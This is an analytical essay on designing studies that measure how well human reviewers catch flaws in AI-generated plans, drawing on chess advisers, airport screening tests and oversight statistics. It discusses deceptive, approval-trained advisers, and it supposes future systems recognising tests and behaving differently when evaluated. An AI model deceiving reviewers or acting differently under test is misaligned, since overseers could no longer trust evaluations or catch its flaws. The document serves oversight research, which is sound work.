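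Plotting detection rates by generation also assumes that the generations are evenly spaced, when one new model may be a much bigger step than the next. Time horizons have a similar problem. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A detection rate plotted against time horizons could therefore seem to hold steady and then drop merely because of the scale.

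### When the measure changes along with the models

Reviewers also change. In Dissanayake's experiment, the repair rate for silent defects rose by nearly 24 points within one session. This is more than twice the ten-point change a series might be designed to detect, and researchers could easily mistake it for a change in the models. Recruiting new reviewers each time would avoid practice on the test itself, but later recruits would still have more experience of AI at work than earlier ones.

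Reviewers won't necessarily get better with experience. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it passed its tests. Such habits could lower the detection rate even if the agents' mistakes stayed the same.

New tools and instructions can have large effects as well. In *Critical or Compliant?*, AI checkers caught 31% of omissions with a general instruction and 79% when the instruction listed types of error. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. If researchers improved their instructions between two generations, they could see a 48-point gain that didn't come from any change in the models. The experiment didn't test whether better instructions would help human checkers as much.

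A test can also become too easy for the models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had this problem with its time horizons. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that would take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some other tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The larger set was nearly saturated by the next month, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, the leading model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that length were unreliable with those tasks. It has since added much longer ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

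As a model saturates a set of tasks, studies of detection rates run out of mistakes for people to review. Collecting 390 natural errors takes about 975 outputs if the model gets 40% of its tasks wrong, but about 19,500 if it gets 2% wrong, and each output needs a reliable answer to check it against. Researchers could switch to harder tasks, as METR did, but the new errors might be easier or harder to catch than the old ones.

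METR could at least run older models on its new tasks and recalculate their results. Researchers studying human review can show an old model's mistakes to today's reviewers, but they can't measure how well reviewers in 2024 would have checked today's models.

A trend on test tasks may also differ from the trend in real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original time horizons doubled about every four months, but models lagged on METR's newer tasks that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Ramez Naam, a commentator, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October, horizons on OpenAI's own internal work grew far more slowly than such trends predicted. He suggests that tests favour neat tasks with answers a computer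 can score. His evidence covers one company over a few months, but detection experiments also favour such tasks because they are easy to score. Even a reliable trend in how well people review short functions might therefore be of little use in predicting how well they will review factory plans.

Future systems may also recognise when researchers are testing them. This could distort a series of detection rates based on a system's own mistakes, though it wouldn't matter much for flaws that researchers plant. A system that was more careful during tests would leave fewer errors to study, and perhaps different ones from those in its ordinary work. If newer models were better at recognising tests, this difference would grow with each generation, and the detection rates would drift even if the experiment stayed the same.

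Finally, researchers can measure a detection rate for each generation of models only if somebody can confirm the flaws. Experts who can do the work themselves can check a doubtful step by redoing it. Once a planner makes plans that no expert could have made, experts lose that check for at least part of the plan, and the detection rate might fall suddenly after declining slowly for years. A curve fitted to earlier models couldn't predict such a drop, because all its data would come from plans that experts could have made.

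## What study designs would come closer to the real task?

Nobody can yet show experts a superhuman planner's factory design and check whether their verdicts are correct, but studies could come much closer to that task than a ten-minute coding exercise does. Researchers could use games in which machines already outplay everyone, test reviewers during their ordinary work, or give teams of reviewers weeks and a budget.

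*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists criteria for a good test of debates between AI systems with a human judge, and most of them also suit plan review. Experimenters have to know the right answer, the wrong answers have to be plausible, and the judge has to know less than the debaters but still be able to check some facts.

They also warn about "tells", signs of lying that people show but an AI system might not. In a game they built, two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also expose the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which might not work on an AI system that lies fluently.

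### Reviewing a chess engine's plans

The best chess and Go programs outplay every human, so a strong player who reviews an engine's plan is judging work she couldn't have produced. A stronger engine can check her verdict. For chess endgames with six pieces or fewer, a database gives the correct play, so researchers needn't rely on an engine's evaluation.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player an AI adviser secretly designed to make the player either win or lose. The player knows how likely each kind is, but not which one is giving the advice. Deceptive advisers would be common enough that the player would do better ignoring all advice than following all of it.

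Suppose a player wins half of her games without advice, and 40% of advisers are friendly. If she follows all of an adviser's suggestions, she always wins with a friendly adviser and always loses with a deceptive one. She would then win 50% of games by ignoring all advice, 40% by always following it, and 70% if she could always tell which kind of adviser she had. A score reliably above 50% would therefore show that she could distinguish good advice from bad at least some of the time.

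Miller and colleagues also suggest having the player choose a move before seeing the advice. She can then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposes, so the researchers can see whether the advice changed her choice. A deceptive adviser has to find moves that look good and fail only later. A friendly adviser can also fail to persuade her, because the best move can look too strange to trust.

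Experiments with superhuman game programs have so far covered only parts of this. For Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, four grandmasters tried to learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They first solved puzzles built around these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

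| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. This suggests that experts can learn to follow some superhuman plans, though the second set of puzzles may have been easier and there was no comparison group. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

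The grandmasters studied only genuine AlphaZero plans. They called some of them "clever" and "very interesting", but they might have said the same about a plan that lost for a subtle reason. A follow-up could show grandmasters a mixture of AlphaZero's plans and altered versions of them, and ask which they would approve.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 people playing the board game Diplomacy, some of the time with advice from a program that plays it better than people do. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and experienced players 6.4%. The researchers planted no bad advice, so the experienced players' low rate may reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. Novices' own first ideas also matched about 80% of the suggested moves, so declining advice didn't always mean disagreeing with it.

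Other chess players have faced deceptive advisers in Deception Chess and in the forum exercise *AI debate*. In *AI debate*, one player was 75% confident in the lying adviser and chose a blunder. But humans acted as the advisers in both exercises.

Researchers could also use chess to test whether novices can stand in for experts. They could limit one engine to a rating of about 2,500 and another to about 3,000, then use a much stronger engine to find which of their plans contain mistakes. Two groups of players would then review plans from both limited engines.

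| Reviewers' rating | Plans from the 2,500 engine | Plans from the 3,000 engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 700 points behind | 1,200 points behind |
| 2,300 | 200 points behind | 700 points behind |

If only the capability gap matters, both groups should miss the same share of flaws when they are 700 points behind. With 30 players per group, each reviewing 40 plans for ten minutes per plan, the study would take 400 hours and cost £16,000 at £40 an hour. If half the plans were flawed, each cell of the table would contain 300 reviews of flawed plans. That is enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points, provided the reviews are independent.

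A factory plan can involve unreliable suppliers and hidden information, which chess lacks. Miller and colleagues suggest moving on from chess to a task in which a player tries to design the cheapest bridge that survives a physics simulation. A deceptive adviser would propose changes that seem helpful but introduce a hidden weakness. This is closer to reviewing a factory plan, although the simulation could be wrong.

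### Planting flaws in ordinary work

Airports already test security screeners with false items during real work. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was false. If it was, she has to check the bag again without the inserted image, in case it also contains a real threat.

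In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of these tests at one European airport. The software had added false items to 2.9% of the images, producing about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners. The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners' scores on the false items predicted how they did in the covert tests. Nobody has made this kind of check for reviewers of AI plans.

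It took about 100 false items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula described how reliability grows with the number of tests. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reaching 0.9, which they consider ideal when scores affect someone's job, would therefore take about 390 items. That is feasible at an airport, where screeners averaged roughly 1,650 tests each over the four years. But if flaws were planted in 2.9% of plans, someone who reviews 250 plans a year would take about 14 years to see 100 planted flaws. For large plans, an organisation could measure its review process as a whole but not each reviewer.

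Planted flaws also have to look natural. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 images from an airport's tests. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an angle that didn't fit its surroundings, and screeners found these items more easily. The researchers estimated that without such images the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The distortion could be larger in a plan, where an altered cost may no longer match the total three pages later. Having the planner rewrite the whole plan around the flaw should help.

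Because the tests run throughout the working day, they can also show the effects of tiredness. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which the detection rate fell by 2% over the first ten minutes of a heavy workload, and faster after that.

An organisation could do the same with plans by keeping a sealed list of planted flaws and blocking every approval until software had checked it against the list. Reviewers would be doing their real jobs, with real deadlines, and most plans would be sound. However, planting flaws would make flaws more common and give reviewers feedback, and both can change how people search, so the measured detection rate would apply only while the organisation kept planting them. The airport software places items at random, whereas a smuggler, or a planner trained to win approval, might find better hiding places.

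### Giving a team three weeks and the right to refuse

A longer exercise could test whether reviewers perform much differently under the conditions an organisation would use for an important decision. Four specialists might spend three weeks reviewing the plan for a simulated factory, with AI critics, a budget for outside tests and permission to question the planner. They could approve the plan, demand changes or reject it. Someone playing the director would press for approval, and rejecting a sound plan would cost the team part of its bonus.

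Irving and Askell argue that researchers have more freedom here than in most social science, because they want to find the best human judgment available, not typical behaviour. They can train reviewers and drop those who do badly. Their model is research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training still improved forecasts a year or two later, and the best forecasters did even better in teams. The comparison is encouraging, but forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and it isn't clear that skill at judging one kind of argument carries over to another.

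*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes several questions that such an exercise could address. AISI wants to know whether people judge AI work better after discussing it or taking more time, which questions they should ask the model, and whether it helps to give more weight to confident reviewers. The last idea looks doubtful, because people in earlier experiments were confident even when they missed errors. AISI also wants someone to try prover-estimator debate with human participants.

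The main problem is cost. At £60 an hour, one team's review would cost £28,800 in wages. In 2025, AISI awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million for alignment research, and even the largest would pay for only 34 reviews.

That is too few to show that a team rarely misses anything. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of missing none of *n* independent flawed plans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

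(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to catch all the flaws in 300 flawed plans. If they missed one, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%. If 5% of plans were flawed, reviewers would have to check 6,000 plans to see 300 flawed ones.

If 17 of the 34 team reviews involved flawed plans and the teams caught all 17, their true miss rate could still be about 16%. Long exercises are therefore better for finding out how teams fail than for measuring how often. If three teams all accepted the same false demand forecast because each member assumed another specialist had checked it, the organisation would know what to fix without knowing the miss rate.

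### Training on one panel and testing on another

In chess, whether a move is good doesn't depend on what the reviewers think, so researchers could test fairly cleanly whether training on approval makes flaws harder to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

Researchers would ask one panel of players to approve or reject several thousand engine plans, and train a model to predict their verdicts. They would then train one adviser to produce plans that the model predicts the panel would approve, and another to produce plans that win. New players would review losing plans from both advisers without knowing which adviser produced each plan. Some of these players would have similar backgrounds to the first panel, and others would differ, such as correspondence players, who are used to analysing a position for days.

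Suppose players like the first panel and correspondence players both catch 60% of the ordinary adviser's flaws. If the first group catches only 40% of the approval-trained adviser's flaws and the correspondence players catch 50%, half of the drop in detection carries over to people with a different background. If none of it carried over, an organisation could protect itself by reserving reviewers with a different background whose judgments aren't used in training, but if all of it did, adding reviewers wouldn't help much. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise treats consistently wrong answers as a separate problem from random noise.

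The forum proposal *Can we trust the judge* describes a related method for debates, in which researchers train one debater to find weaknesses while keeping the other fixed. It also proposes modeling the human judge with signal detection theory, which would help here too.

The test would cost more than ordinary chess reviews because someone has to collect the verdicts and train the advisers. It would also leave out any strategy that works on experts in business or medicine but has no equivalent in chess.

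### One complete study

The study below combines engine plans, approval training and rare flaws. Its figures are illustrative, but it could run more or less as written.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Material | 200 chess positions, each with one sound plan and two losing plans |
| Losing plans | One that an engine alters without regard to reviewers, and one from an approval-trained adviser |
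| Reviewers | 80 players rated 2,000–2,300, split at random into two groups of 40 |
| Prevalence | 50% losing plans for one group, 10% for the other |
| Workload | 100 plans each, at ten minutes per plan, over four weeks |
| Payment | Hourly wage plus a bonus: 1 point for approving a sound plan, minus 9 for approving a losing one, 0 for rejecting |

Reviewers would see each position only once. They would write down their own plan, then read the engine's plan and estimate the probability that it loses. They would then approve or reject the engine's plan, marking the move where it goes wrong if they reject it. The researchers would tell each group how common losing plans were but give no feedback until the end, because people overseeing a superhuman planner would rarely get any.

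In the group with 10% losing plans, approving everything earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points per plan, the same as rejecting everything. Reviewers can therefore earn a bonus only by telling losing plans from good ones. In the other group, anyone who approves everything loses four points per plan on average.

The researchers would report the miss rate, the false alarm rate and *d′* for each group and each kind of flaw. They would also report how often reviewers who rejected a losing plan had found its actual flaw.

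The first group would review losing plans 2,000 times and the second 400 times. If detection rates are near 50% and reviewers differ modestly in skill (a correlation of 0.05 between one person's results), the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups. Each of the second group's 400 losing plans would go to one reviewer. If the reviewers caught all 400, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.75% by the rule of three. The actual limit would be somewhat higher because each person would review ten of these plans.

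The reviews would take 1,333 hours and cost about £53,000 at £40 an hour. Even with another £100,000 to prepare the plans and train the adviser, the study would be well within the range of AISI's grants. The design wouldn't address teamwork, real consequences or facts missing from the plan.

### Predicting what happens at work

Researchers could then check whether such results hold outside the lab. Before starting, they would publish three predictions about an organisation that already reviews AI plans: which reviewers will do best, whether a change in procedure will reduce misses, and what the miss rate will be. Reviewers might, for example, sketch their own plan before reading the AI's. The organisation would plant flaws in its ordinary work for a year and use the new procedure in a random half of cases. An outside team would score the predictions.

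The third prediction is the most likely to fail. A forecast based on the lab rate would have been badly wrong for the radiologists in Evans's study. Irving and Askell also expect comparisons between methods to hold up better than absolute success rates as AI systems advance.

The researchers need to publish their predictions in advance because otherwise they could find a reason afterwards why any result fitted the lab findings. Creating the planted flaws would be the study's main expense, but the study also needs an organisation willing to let outsiders publish how often its reviewers fail.

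### What researchers shouldn't test

Planting flaws in real work could cause the harm that review is supposed to prevent, because a company might build the altered plan if the removal software failed. Like airport screeners, reviewers should know that their employer uses such tests, even if they don't know when. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which would be unfair to plan reviewers who had seen only a handful of planted flaws.

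Studies with deceptive advisers could also produce dangerous designs. Miller and colleagues point out that a saboteur could use a bridge design with a hidden fatal weakness, and that an engineer might copy it by accident if it were mislabelled. An adviser that won by persuading people to design a deadly virus in a simulation would in effect be searching for biological weapons that look beneficial. Miller and colleagues suggest erasing some strategies before anyone sees them. Chess is much safer, and researchers studying dangerous subjects could plant ordinary cost or scheduling errors instead of deadly flaws.

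Publishing the flaws that fool people could also spoil later tests, since developers might include them in training data. The researchers could instead publish their methods and miss rates and keep the plans private. Field tests also have an access problem, because the work being audited may contain sensitive details. AISI wants tools that redact or paraphrase material so that people can audit AI work without seeing those details.

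### Strategies that nobody has thought of

A test can contain only the flaws that its designers, or the systems they use, can produce. A superhuman planner might mislead reviewers in a way no one has imagined, and even a perfect record in all these studies would be little evidence that reviewers could catch it. Irving and Askell acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that researchers can't rule out a better dishonest strategy, however well they train their debaters.

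Chess engines weaken the objection somewhat, because they can find strategies their designers never considered. AlphaZero's plans surprised grandmasters by breaking familiar principles, and an adviser trained to deceive might surprise them too, though it would still be limited to chess. Miller and colleagues accept that their games wouldn't prepare anyone for a system that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests, and they worry that developers who had outwitted a chess adviser might become overconfident.

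The rule of three doesn't cover new kinds of flaw either. Suppose reviewers miss none of 300 flawed plans. By the rule, their miss rate on flaws of that kind is at most about 1%. But if a tenth of a future planner's flaws are of a kind that the test didn't include and reviewers never notice, reviewers could miss about 11% of its flaws overall.

Irving and Askell worried mainly that experiments would show a method working when it doesn't, and thought a negative result might be easier to believe. An organisation could therefore reasonably drop a procedure that failed these tests. If a procedure passed, the organisation would still need other protection, such as carrying out the plan in small, reversible steps, against flaws the tests didn't cover.
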